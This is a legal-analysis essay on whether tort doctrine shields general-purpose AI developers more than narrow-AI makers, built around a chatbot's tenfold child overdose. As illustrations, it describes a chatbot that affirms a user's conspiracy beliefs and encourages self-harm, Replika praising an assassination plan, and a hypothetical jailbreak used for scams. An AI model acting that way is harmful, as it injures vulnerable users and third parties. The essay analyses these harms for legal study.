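# Does general-purpose AI face less legal liability than narrow AI, and does that reward building broader systems?

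## How injury law assigns blame, and what makes a model general

Tort law lets people sue whoever injured them and collect money for the injury. American judges have made most of it, case by case, and each state has its own version. It applies to new technologies even before legislatures write statutes about them. This matters for artificial intelligence because American regulators have so far imposed few rules on the leading AI companies. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Ramakrishnan (2026) expects tort law to be the main way AI is governed until regulators impose more.

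A narrow AI model does one job, such as reading X-rays or steering a car. A general-purpose model, which many sources call a foundation model, does many unrelated jobs, and its developer (the company that trains and releases it) sells it without one fixed use. Injury law mostly makes people pay for harms they could have foreseen. The developer of a medical dosing program can easily foresee a wrong dose, but the developer of a general-purpose model can argue that it foresaw no particular use. If courts accept that argument, developers of general-purpose models have a legal advantage, and perhaps a reason to build broader systems than they otherwise would.

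### Negligence, through one wrong dose

Most injury claims are for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Open Casebook, a free library of law teaching materials, lists the usual elements courts examine: duty, breach, cause, proximate cause and harm.

Suppose a father asks a computer program how much liquid paracetamol to give his feverish two-year-old. The program gives a dose ten times too high, he follows it, and the child's liver fails. The program could be a narrow model that a company sells only for calculating children's doses, or a general chatbot that the father also uses for recipes and work emails. The chatbot version is plausible. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reported in July 2026 on a man who alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

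To win, the family must show five things about the company:

- **Duty of care.** The company had a legal obligation to take reasonable care toward people like this child. Without it the claim fails at once.
- **Breach.** The company fell short of that care, for instance by releasing the program without a check that compares each dose with the child's weight.
- **Cause.** The child would have been unharmed but for the breach. If the father had misread the bottle and would have given the same amount anyway, the company does not pay.
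- **Scope of liability**, which older cases call proximate cause. The injury is of a kind the company should answer for, and not a remote or freakish consequence.
- **Damage.** The child suffered a loss that courts compensate. Liver failure plainly counts; claims for purely emotional harm face tighter limits.

Cause and damage are much the same for the two programs. Any legal difference between them has to come from duty, breach or scope of liability, all of which depend partly on foreseeability.

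### Foreseeability at three points

The foreseeability test for duty is loose. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* (1992), decided by the Supreme Court of Florida, a power company's employee had marked where it was safe to dig, and Thomas McCain's trenching machine hit a buried cable in what, on some of the evidence, was a safe area. A jury awarded him $175,000. An appeals court reversed the award because it thought the injury unforeseeable, but the Supreme Court reinstated it. The court explained that duty, which the judge decides, depends on whether the defendant's conduct foreseeably created a broad "zone of risk" for others. It described duty as a minimal threshold for "opening the courthouse doors." Whether McCain's particular accident was foreseeable was a question of proximate cause, and so for the jury.

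The dosing company cannot seriously deny that it created a zone of risk around sick children. The chatbot company has a stronger argument that it did not, since dosing was one of countless things its customers might use the product for. That argument still looks weak under the Florida test, because the risk of people acting on wrong health answers would be enough to create such a zone. But much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm, and critics quoted in *Foreseeability Conventions* complain that judges can make virtually any consequence foreseeable or unforeseeable.

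Courts in some states no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty of care. In *A.W. v. Lancaster County School District 0001* (2010), an intruder had assaulted a kindergarten pupil in a school restroom. The trial judge ended the case before trial after finding the assault unforeseeable. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed, holding that foreseeability is a question of fact to be considered when deciding whether the defendant breached its duty. It followed the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential but non-binding summary of the law. The Restatement says that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of care, and that judges should make exceptions only for reasons of policy or principle that they spell out.

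This affects how much a developer's defense is worth. A company that persuades a judge it owed no duty gets out of the lawsuit early. In Nebraska, a company that says it could not have foreseen medical use must usually argue that to a jury, after paying for most of a lawsuit. The judge can decide the question only where reasonable people could not disagree.

At the breach stage, foreseeability becomes a matter of degree. The standard formula comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, ran onto a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called nearby tugs with pumps for help. To decide whether the barge's owner had been careless, Judge Learned Hand used three quantities: the probability of the accident (P), the size of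 the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Care is required when B < P × L. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

Suppose the weight check on the dosing answer costs $200,000 a year and would remove a 2 percent yearly chance of an injury that causes $15 million in harm. Then P × L = 0.02 × $15,000,000 = $300,000. That is more than the check costs, so a company that leaves it out is negligent.

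Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, points out that the drafters of the Restatement built foreseeability into two of Hand's three variables by referring to the "foreseeable likelihood" and "foreseeable severity" of harm. Jurors therefore use the figures a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, not those known in hindsight. If a reasonable chatbot developer would have put the chance at 0.5 percent, P × L falls to $75,000, and leaving out the check is not a breach even though the true chance was 2 percent. This rule can save a company a substantial amount of money if it had good reason not to expect a use.

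A company can still be liable for a risk it did not foresee if a reasonable company would have foreseen it. Zipursky also notes a comment in the Restatement that reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out how likely an injury is. Ignorance would therefore be a weak defense for a chatbot company that never looked into whether people ask its product about medicines.

The Restatement limits the scope of liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. Zipursky gives the textbook example of a father who hands his child a loaded gun, which the child drops on someone's foot. Handing over the gun was negligent and caused the injury, but the father is not liable for it. His conduct was negligent because the gun might be fired, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. (Zipursky adds that dropping the gun was foreseeable, so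 this test and the foreseeability test overlap but can give different results.) By the same reasoning, a father who trips on the stairs while reading the chatbot's wrong dose has no claim for his broken wrist, though an overdose would fall within the risk. The Supreme Court of Florida held that it does not matter whether a defendant could foresee exactly how an injury would happen, as long as the chain of events was not freakish.

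This stage matters most for AI developers when someone else's act comes between the model and the injury, as when a user asks for a dangerous dose in order to poison a relative. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a modern trend in which misuse by a third party cuts off the defendant's liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. They also warn that foreseeability is "somewhat nebulous and pliable" in practice, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it unfair to make the defendant pay. This is one reason to be wary of confident predictions that general-purpose models will face either more or less liability.

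### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it took all due care. If strict liability applied to the wrong dose, the family would not have to prove breach, and the developer's estimate of P would no longer decide the case.

One form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is in the community. They think developing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify, since only a few firms do it and the harms might be very large. But they note that judges are reluctant to add activities to the list and seldom apply this kind of liability to a manufacturer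 once the dangerous object has left its possession.

Products liability, the set of rules that makes sellers liable for defective products, is the more likely route. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes its three types of defect and their history. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a hairline crack that makes a soda bottle explode, and liability for it is strict. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, and most courts now judge it by weighing the design's risks against its usefulness. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about dangers that are not obvious, and courts ask whether the maker acted reasonably.

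In the dosing case, a corrupted copy of the model might count as a manufacturing defect if it gave answers the intended version would not. The missing weight check would be a design defect, and the failure to warn that the program is unreliable for children's doses would be a warning defect. The family's best arguments concern design and warnings, where the tests resemble those for negligence, so a products liability claim would still involve a dispute over reasonable care.

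The family also might not be able to bring such a claim at all, because American state courts have not settled whether software is a product. They have traditionally treated it as a service. *The Non-Product Defense* quotes a 2025 fifty-state survey by the law professor Asaf Lubin, which found "widespread doctrinal inconsistencies" on the question. That year a federal trial court in Florida treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that the complaint persuaded the judge by tracing the alleged harm to defects in the app's design. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the ruling as part of a possible shift in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

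State judges do not have to follow it, and developers are contesting the point. In coordinated California cases, OpenAI described ChatGPT as a "software based service," the National Law Review reported in May 2026. In October, OpenAI told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Sharkey proposes dropping the old tests and letting claims proceed where the technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm.

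This uncertainty applies to narrow systems too. The maker of a narrow dosing app could also argue that its software is not a product, although software built into a physical device has generally counted as part of one.

### What makes a model general

Narrow and general-purpose models differ first in how they are trained. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer of a narrow model starts with a task, collects examples paired with the correct answers, and adjusts the model until it reproduces those answers. A dosing model might learn from thousands of records giving a child's age and weight, the drug and the right amount. A developer of a general-purpose language model starts with an enormous quantity of text, hides words in it and trains the model to fill them in. This is called self-supervision, because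 the correct answers come from the text itself. At this stage the model hasn't been trained for any medical task, but it learns what it needs to complete sentences about medicines, as it does for many other subjects.

Developers then improve the model further, including by fine-tuning, which is additional training on a smaller, more specialized dataset. The resulting system, which Ramakrishnan calls "polymathic" and "protean," works across many fields and can serve as a conversation partner, a tool, or an agent that carries out plans. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and its competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks."

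Breadth also changes how a developer can test a model. The maker of the dosing model can set aside some of its records, run the model on them and count the errors, which helps estimate P in Hand's formula. A general-purpose developer has no single task to measure, and Wang and colleagues describe the link between scores on general tests and performance in real use as often "quite tenuous." This can help either side in court, because the general-purpose developer may honestly not know its error rate on children's doses but could have tested for it.

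The chain of firms between developer and user also affects what a developer can foresee. A narrow system's developer often works closely with its customer, so both know what the system is for and can foresee what might go wrong. A general-purpose model may pass through one firm that fine-tunes it and another that builds it into an app before any user sees it. If a startup fine-tunes a general-purpose model on pharmacy questions and sells it as a dosing assistant, the father sees a narrow product. The original model's developer may never have heard of that product, and after fine-tuning nobody can cleanly separate the startup's contribution from the developer's. Wang and colleagues conclude that many final uses will be "hard, if not impossible, to foresee," but they do not think this should excuse developers, who keep control over the systems they release.

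Their conclusion fits the startup case better than the chatbot case. Many developers also sell their own chatbots directly to the public, which makes the chain short. After a lawsuit like the pastor's, a developer can hardly claim to be surprised that people take medical advice from its chatbot. Wang and colleagues also argue that a complex model's specific outputs may be unforeseeable even when the field of use is foreseeable. That argument may help a developer on breach, but it helps very little on duty, at least in Florida, where a foreseeable zone of risk is enough to create a duty.

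### Three claims to keep apart

The suspicion that injury law rewards general-purpose models combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that *generality lowers liability* is about law. It holds if a developer can expect to pay less because its model is general, an effect this report calls a liability shield. The fair comparison is between the two versions of the father's story, which have the same wrong answer and the same injured child. A general model's developer could pay less for each injury and still pay more in total, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can give many more wrong answers than a dosing app.

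The claim that lower liability leads developers to choose breadth is about what companies do. The breadth incentive is the extra private gain from generality that comes from liability rules rather than from users. Economic models can show when this incentive should exist, but liability protection worth a few million dollars would hardly sway a company that already expects to earn billions from a general model.

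*Breadth adds risk.* This is a claim about technology and its uses. A model with more abilities can cause more kinds of harm. But it might also detect from the rest of the conversation that the patient is two years old, which a narrow calculator with no field for age could not do. If broader models turned out to be no more dangerous, a liability shield could still leave the injured child's family without compensation, but it would not push developers toward more dangerous systems.

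## The case that generality shields developers

Phone companies are not held liable for crimes that their customers organize by phone, nor are computer makers for crimes that people plan on laptops. Wang and colleagues use these examples to show a "general aversion" in the law to blaming the creators of general-purpose systems that have substantial lawful uses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, claiming that providers of "platform" technologies, in which it includes AI, have "significant or near-total protections" against tort claims over misuse. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), says that the creator of a model can no more ensure that nobody uses it harmfully than the developer of a web browser or calculator could.

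If courts treat AI the same way, the chatbot company in the father's story has better defenses than the dosing company. It can argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, blame whoever acted after it, deny that it was careless, or point to the other firms that helped make the product. But some of these defenses would protect the developer of a narrow system just as well.

### No use in particular

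The dosing company advertised a program that calculates children's doses, and that advertising is the best evidence against it. The chatbot company advertised no such use, and it can cite Wang and colleagues, who observe that many final uses of a general-purpose model are hard to foresee. Raman, Shen and colleagues face the same difficulty in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* when they ask what fairness rules could require of a model whose uses are often unknown in advance.

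This defense is strongest for rare uses. If one in a million of the chatbot's 500 million users asks it to convert a dog's painkiller dose into a dose for a toddler, that is 500 people, and the company may know nothing about it until a child falls ill. A program that accepts only a child's age, a weight and one of forty children's medicines has no comparable range of unusual uses, so the chatbot's protection comes from its generality. That protection does not extend to common uses, such as questions about paracetamol, and a court that describes the harm as "wrong medical advice" will see even the painkiller conversion as foreseeable.

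Some of the protection comes from the developer not stating a purpose for the product, rather than from the product's breadth. A company that advertises a general-purpose model as a family health assistant gives up much of this defense, even though the model is as broad as before. Breadth helps by making it believable that the product has no particular purpose, which nobody would accept of a dosing calculator.

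Complexity is also separate from generality. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, traces the worry about unpredictable machines to Andreas Matthias, who coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Matthias argued that a learning machine may act in ways its manufacturer can neither foresee nor control, so society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. Narrow systems can have this problem too. A self-driving car may use a model that only detects pedestrians, but its engineers may still be unable to explain why it missed someone.

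General-purpose developers may also find it easier to stay ignorant of their models' risks. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing those risks. A company that sold a dosing tool without testing its doses would appall a jury, but a chatbot company that never tested its dosing advice could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had been testing other things.

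### Someone else acts before the injury

A chatbot usually does no harm until someone asks it for something and acts on the answer, so the developer can nearly always point to another person's decision. The father's decision to follow the chatbot's answer is a weak defense, because people ask for doses in order to give them. The defense is stronger if a user deliberately tricks the model or a downstream firm alters it. Suppose the developer trained its model to require a child's weight before naming a dose, and the pharmacy startup's fine-tuning accidentally removed that requirement. The developer would blame the startup for the overdose, and the outcome would probably depend on whether the developer should have expected fine-tuning to have such effects.

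Makers of narrow products can use this defense too. Krook recounts the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the companionship app Replika that he meant to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for Chail's crime but did not focus on Replika's liability, which the prosecution of Chail did not require. Companionship is a fairly narrow use, but if someone had sued Replika, the company could have pointed to Chail's criminal choice as readily as the developer of a general chatbot could.

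Most American states let jurors divide blame by percentages, so a claim can survive even when someone else contributed to the harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) is a study of how mock jurors do this. In one scenario, a novelist emails his unpublished novel to friends as an ordinary PDF, having forgotten his publisher's advice to consider view-only links. One friend uploads the file to a chatbot and asks for feedback. The chatbot's developer trains on uploads unless users opt out, a later version of the model reproduces key excerpts, and the publisher cancels a $100,000 deal. The friend could have opted out or written the feedback himself, and the company could have asked for explicit consent. If jurors put 40 percent of the blame on the company, it would typically owe $40,000.

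The author would face a different obstacle, because the duty to avoid causing purely financial loss is narrow. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious gap in negligence law as it applies to AI. A developer who carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer may owe the consumer nothing. The gap depends more on the kind of loss than on the kind of model, and it would also apply to a bot built only to sell insurance. But a general-purpose model can do more jobs in which the likely harm is financial or emotional, so its developer may benefit more often.

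Developers also use contracts to put responsibility on users. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) reports that the terms of generative AI services make users wholly responsible for their inputs, including for judging whether they infringe copyright. It objects that the company alone determines the model that turns those inputs into outputs. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, add that providers can use such terms to opt out of legal requirements and gain an advantage in disputes, though very few users read them. The terms generally don't bind a stranger whom a user injures, because the stranger never agreed to them. They also don't depend on generality, since the developer of a narrow product such as a dosing app can use the same clauses.

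The developer's main protection here is that its connection to the injury is remote. Generality adds to that protection indirectly, because a model that can be misused in more ways has more misuses that its developer could not have expected.

### No standard of care for every use

To prove breach, the family has to identify a precaution that a careful company would have taken. For the dosing program, they can point to medical practice, where checking a child's dose against the child's weight is routine. A general chatbot also drafts contracts, writes code and helps with car repairs, and no single profession's standard practices cover all of those tasks.

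The law professor Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers are currently liable only if they failed to take "well-established precautionary measures" that would have prevented the injury. Weil imagines that OpenAI does all the standard testing before releasing GPT-5 (then unreleased), and someone gets around the model's safeguards and uses it to run a massive internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

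Weil explains this with a car accident. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, Weil expects courts not to ask whether it was reasonable to train and deploy a powerful AI system with poorly understood capabilities. The same reasoning extends to breadth. A court would ask whether the chatbot company had tested its medical answers, but probably not whether one product should have offered medical answers, legal advice and computer code to half a billion people.

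Leaving that question unasked could save developers a lot of money. Suppose each use of a model still causes $100,000 of harm a year after every reasonable precaution. A developer whose model has 400 uses then causes $40 million of harm a year and owes nothing for it under negligence law. But 400 companies whose narrow models have one use each would together cause the same $40 million of harm and also owe nothing. As the SUV example suggests, the gap Weil describes exists throughout negligence law, so it protects a decision to build a broader model only in the way it protects a decision to drive more.

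Lawyers can also challenge specific behaviors of a broad model. It is hard to win by arguing that a company should not have built such a general model, but lawyers can point to a specific precaution the company left out, such as making the model refuse to give doses for children under three. The company would reply that refusing deprives other parents of useful advice, and the court would have to decide how much weight to give that benefit.

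*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) provides a technical argument for the developer's side. It observes that a toaster cannot design a bioweapon, but it also cannot do much besides make toast. Computers and generative AI systems can do many things, and no single method will block every harmful use without destroying the flexibility that makes them valuable. The computer scientist Ed Felten calls the belief that such a method exists the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer." This is a good argument against a law that demands harmless models, but a weaker defense to a negligence claim, because the family needs only one precaution that would have prevented this overdose, and the weight check would be enough.

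The developer's best reply is that checking every risky use would cost too much. If its model has 5,000 risky uses and each needs its own $200,000 check, checking them all costs $1 billion a year. The family will point to the one check that would have cost $200,000 and prevented $300,000 of expected harm. The company will answer that it had no way to know beforehand which of the 5,000 checks that was. This answer depends on generality, since a company whose product has one use knows which use to check. Its strength depends on the facts. Children's doses are an obvious place to start checking, and one precaution may cover many uses, as when a developer trains its model to ask for missing details before it gives any quantity that could be dangerous.

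Proving carelessness is expensive even when it is possible. Ramakrishnan calls this the proof-of-breach problem and writes that it is "not particular to the context of foundation models or AI." An opaque narrow model could require the same expert witnesses as a general one. When a chatbot has behaved outrageously, such as by encouraging a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan expects the family to find enough evidence of negligence to reach a jury. But the cost of gathering that evidence lowers settlements and may deter some people from suing. A $300,000 claim with an even chance of success is worth $150,000 before costs, so a family that must spend $200,000 on expert witnesses has no financial reason to bring it.

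### Many firms, one injury

A single AI product may involve suppliers of data and computing power, the model's developer, a hosting service, a firm that adapts the model and another that builds the application. Each can blame the others. Krook compares this to the problem of "many hands" in business ethics, in which a company does something harmful but no one person is clearly responsible. With an AI agent, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, outside tools and other agents may each contribute to the harm.

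Having many possible defendants need not hurt the family's case. In products liability, as Wang and colleagues explain, everyone in the chain of sale is liable to the injured person, and the companies then dispute who finally pays. Suppliers of component parts are treated more leniently, but that protection depends on a court being able to tell the component from the finished product. Fine-tuning makes that harder. In the pharmacy startup's case, a court would have to work out how the startup changed the model, what the changes did and whether they led to the overdose. Wang and colleagues expect such inquiries to make lawsuits longer and more expensive. They also note that models cross borders easily, so the firms involved may be in different countries under different laws.

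Contracts can shift more of the liability onto smaller firms. During the debate over the EU's AI Act, the AI Now Institute warned that a standard legal disclaimer could let the original developer "off the hook" and leave sole responsibility with downstream firms that lack the resources and access to reduce the risks. The startup may have to accept such terms, because only a few companies supply the leading models, and Wang and colleagues consider their market power immense. If the startup has $50,000 in the bank and no insurance, a judgment against it alone will not pay for a child's liver transplant.

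Blame can be spread across many companies even when the product isn't general-purpose. An ordinary car, for example, contains parts from hundreds of suppliers. And a company that trains a general-purpose model and sells it as its own chatbot has hardly anyone to share the blame with. Still, so many firms build on the same model because it is general, so generality often leads to a long chain of companies, and in the startup's case the developer would benefit from that.

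### Why other uses might excuse a harmful one

Suppose all these defenses fail because the chatbot company foresaw the overdose, nobody else intervened, a cheap check would have prevented it and no other firm was involved. The company might still say that its product is a general-purpose technology, used mostly for recipes and work emails. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find this excuse intuitive at first and then puzzling. It is unclear why a technology's good uses should override its harmful ones, since the recipes do not help the child. Grimmelmann and Widder do not reject the excuse outright, but they argue that other factors determine when it is persuasive.

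The history of the telephone suggests that factors other than generality affect liability. Telephone and telegraph companies were common carriers, as railroads were. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes an opinion explaining that a railroad could not turn passengers away merely because it knew they were going to a bookmaker's gambling house. "Common carriers are not the censors of public or private morals," the opinion says. Courts denied telephone and telegraph companies the power to police their customers, and for that reason did not hold them responsible for what the customers did. This reasoning has little to do with generality, since it also protected railroads, which did little but move people and goods along a track. AI developers are in a different position because they can refuse requests and close accounts.

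*On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2019), a paper about ethics rather than law, suggests five features that affect how far developers share responsibility for what others do with their software. Developers tend to bear less responsibility if the software is general-purpose or close to the hardware, and more if it is risky, involves sensitive data or has users they do not know or control. The code that operates a touch screen is an easy case for less responsibility, because every app on the device uses it, so knowing that an app does so reveals almost nothing about the app's dangers.

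The chatbot is much harder to excuse on these criteria. It is general-purpose, but it also gives advice about medicines, takes in details of a child's health and is open to nearly anyone. Wolf and colleagues say that no feature automatically takes priority, so breadth alone would not decide whether the developer is responsible. They also think responsibility weakens each time one piece of software is built into another. That would help the developer whose model the pharmacy startup adapted more than the developer whose own chatbot answered the father.

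## The case that generality exposes developers to more claims

A company that sells a model for almost any purpose should expect almost any kind of harm. Some users will ask about medicines and take the wrong dose, and others will ask for malware. A dosing calculator has one obvious way of injuring someone, while a chatbot has many. If the company argues that it foresaw no particular use, that seems more like an admission of fault than a defense, because inviting every use includes inviting the dangerous ones.

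Ramakrishnan agrees that the foreseeable range of a foundation model's misuses is "vast," but concludes that this makes it much harder for a developer to anticipate the harmful ones, or to insure against them, than it would be for the maker of a narrow model. Both points can be true, because what a company could foresee depends on how broadly a court describes the harm.

### Three descriptions of one injury

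Suppose a man uses a general chatbot for work emails for a year, then loses his job and starts telling the chatbot about a conspiracy against him. Over several weeks it agrees with him and eventually encourages him to harm himself, which he does. His family sues the developer.

If the court describes the harm as "someone is hurt," every injury from every product is foreseeable, so the test excludes nothing. The maker of the dosing calculator, or of a ladder, would fare no better under it than the chatbot company.

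If the harm is described as "a user in crisis is encouraged to self-harm," whether the developer should expect it depends on the product. A company whose chatbot discusses anything with 500 million people has to expect that some of them are in crisis. If one in 10,000 is in crisis in a given week, that is 50,000 people. The dosing calculator does not hold conversations, so its maker has no reason to expect this harm.

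Any accident becomes unforeseeable if it is described in enough detail. Nobody could have foreseen that this exchange would harm this user, because the developer would have had to predict the man's job loss, his beliefs and the chatbot's exact replies. Similarly, the dosing company could not have predicted that a particular father would mistype a particular weight.

Only the middle description treats the two companies differently, and it counts against the general-purpose developer. The case for greater exposure therefore depends on courts using a similar description, which they mostly do at two of the three stages. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026, Journal of Tort Law) reports that most state courts do not require the exact injury to have been foreseeable when they decide whether a defendant was careless. When deciding scope of liability, courts usually ask whether the injury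 was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk," though jurors also look at what happened to the particular plaintiff. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) accepts that developers cannot entirely foresee what their systems will do. According to Abungu, Herbosch considers it enough that a reasonable developer could have foreseen the category of harm.

Duty is less favorable to the family. Abungu relies on a 2011 survey by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, who found that most state courts consider the particular plaintiff's injury or risk when deciding duty. Only a few consistently ask whether the defendant created a general range of risk. In the other states, a developer has some chance of persuading a judge to accept the third description before a jury hears the case.

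### Ordinary dangers, odd accidents

Courts have long dealt with foreseeable dangers that cause injury in bizarre ways. The best-known example is *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, a 1949 Mississippi case. A worker was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat ran out of the machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The worker died, and Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire* recounts that his family won at trial and the employer appealed. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) explains that the employer still had to pay because anyone could have foreseen that gasoline near a flame might explode, even if not that a burning rat would set it off.

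Abungu cites two more cases of this kind. In one, a collision derailed a railroad engine and sent it around a circular track until it hit a passenger in a second crash. In the other, a taxi ran into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. Both courts held that the injury was foreseeable. By the same reasoning, if the chatbot company should have guarded against encouraging self-harm, it gains little by stressing how strange the man's conversations were. The conspiracy theory, like the burning rat, would be only the unusual way a foreseeable harm came about.

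Rane goes further, arguing that because developers know AI models sometimes behave erratically, erratic behavior is itself a foreseeable risk, and the form it takes should not matter. On this view, a developer also should not be able to argue in its defense that it did not understand its own model. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbor's land, ignored repeated fire warnings and later claimed that he had not been intelligent enough to see the danger. The court still held him to the standard of a reasonable person.

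The haystack case supports Rane better than the rat case does. In the rat case, the Mississippi employer had tolerated a specific danger, gasoline near a flame, that a specific precaution would have removed. "Erratic behavior" is almost as broad a description of the risk as "someone is hurt." If a description that broad were enough, a developer could be liable for nearly anything its model did, and the careless act would be releasing the model at all. Courts rarely go that far in negligence cases.

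### When the developer chose the unpredictability

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, give developers a stronger version of the unforeseeability defense. Abungu imagines a hospital that lets an agent schedule its surgeries. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Abungu expects the developer to argue that the death was unforeseeable because the path to it was novel, complex or obscure. The developer might, for example, blame an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data.

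Abungu thinks this defense puts responsibility in the wrong place, because the developer chose to build something it could not predict. The argument draws on work by Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar about abstraction, the engineering practice of specifying a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, ignores where the water and beans come from. Developers of AI agents similarly specify a goal and let training find a way to reach it. They use enormous neural networks because these outperform methods that people can inspect, such as decision trees and written rules. They also reward a model for good results instead of programming each decision. Abungu argues that developers who have benefited from these choices should not escape liability by pointing to the unpredictability that came with them.

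Abungu considers three objections:

- Opacity may be an inherent property of complex systems and not something developers choose. Abungu replies that building such systems is abstraction taken to an extreme, and that developers who ignore known risks while doing it are making a choice.
- AI companies spend heavily on research into how their models work. Abungu regards this as a late attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first.
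- The whole industry builds models this way. Courts have often found, however, that an industry's customary practice was not careful enough.

The first reply is the least convincing for general-purpose models. A developer who wants to sell one product that schedules operations, writes code and answers emails has no transparent alternative, because no decision tree can do all three. But a more transparent narrow program might well handle scheduling alone, so using an opaque general agent in an operating theater looks like a real choice, although the hospital made part of that choice.

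Abungu would change the law only at the duty stage. Courts in Oregon effectively presume that harm was foreseeable, and Abungu would leave them alone. In states that follow the Restatement, such as Iowa and Nebraska, Abungu would confine the policy exceptions to extraordinary situations such as serious threats to national security. In states such as New York, where judges examine the facts of each case closely, Abungu proposes a new test. Courts would treat as foreseeable any personal injury, to anyone, caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. (Misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what people intended.)

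The heart patient's family would pass this test easily. They would not need to show that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error, or trace it to a particular design choice. They would still have to prove carelessness and scope of liability, and the developer could argue on both points that it could not have foreseen the death. The test does not cover purely financial losses. It also applies only to agents that can carry out several steps on their own, so it would not help the father who asked an ordinary chatbot for a dose.

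The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from duty. They doubt that liability for unforeseeable harms would make anyone more careful, since people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that jurors would still consider foreseeability later in the case, and that a broader duty might encourage developers to use more transparent models. Abungu also responds to the worry that the change would discourage innovation, arguing that it would affect few cases and leave careful developers with a defense.

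The proposal would apply equally to an agent built only to schedule operations, so it would not make generality a disadvantage. But it would remove a way to end lawsuits early that probably helps developers of general-purpose agents most, because they can point to the widest range of unexpected outcomes.

### Harm that someone else chooses to do

Lawsuits over misuse are harder to win, because a third person decided to cause the harm. But the Restatement accepts that a defendant can be careless by enabling another person's misconduct. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) gives the example of Owen, who hands his car keys to Duncan although he knows that Duncan is very drunk. Duncan then runs down Petra. A court would very likely find that Owen had been careless.

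RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 report by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, applies this principle to AI. According to its key findings, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024), most American courts hold defendants liable for negligently enabling someone else to cause harm if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The precautions that leading developers already take and the public debate about AI misuse will tend to show that such harm was foreseeable, though the novelty of many of these risks may suggest otherwise.

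The report also warns that courts will differ. Some hold a defendant liable only if the misconduct was especially easy to foresee, and others may reject claims even when it was foreseeable. States already disagree about whether gun manufacturers are liable for foreseeable misuse. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have openly protected the manufacturers, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society or hard for judges to manage.

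Disagreement among states can itself be expensive for a developer. If someone uses a model to write a computer worm that damages property in thirty states, the developer may face lawsuits in all of them, and a victory in Ohio does not bind judges in Texas. According to the RAND report, the cost and risk of such litigation are likely to create strong pressure to settle.

Misuse also becomes easier to foresee once it has happened. RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* makes this point about self-driving cars, where a manufacturer's liability for a criminal hack is likely to depend partly on whether anyone knew that hackers had exploited the flaw before. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users will hear about most common kinds of misuse fairly quickly, and after many scams of the same type it can hardly claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

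### What developers have already written down

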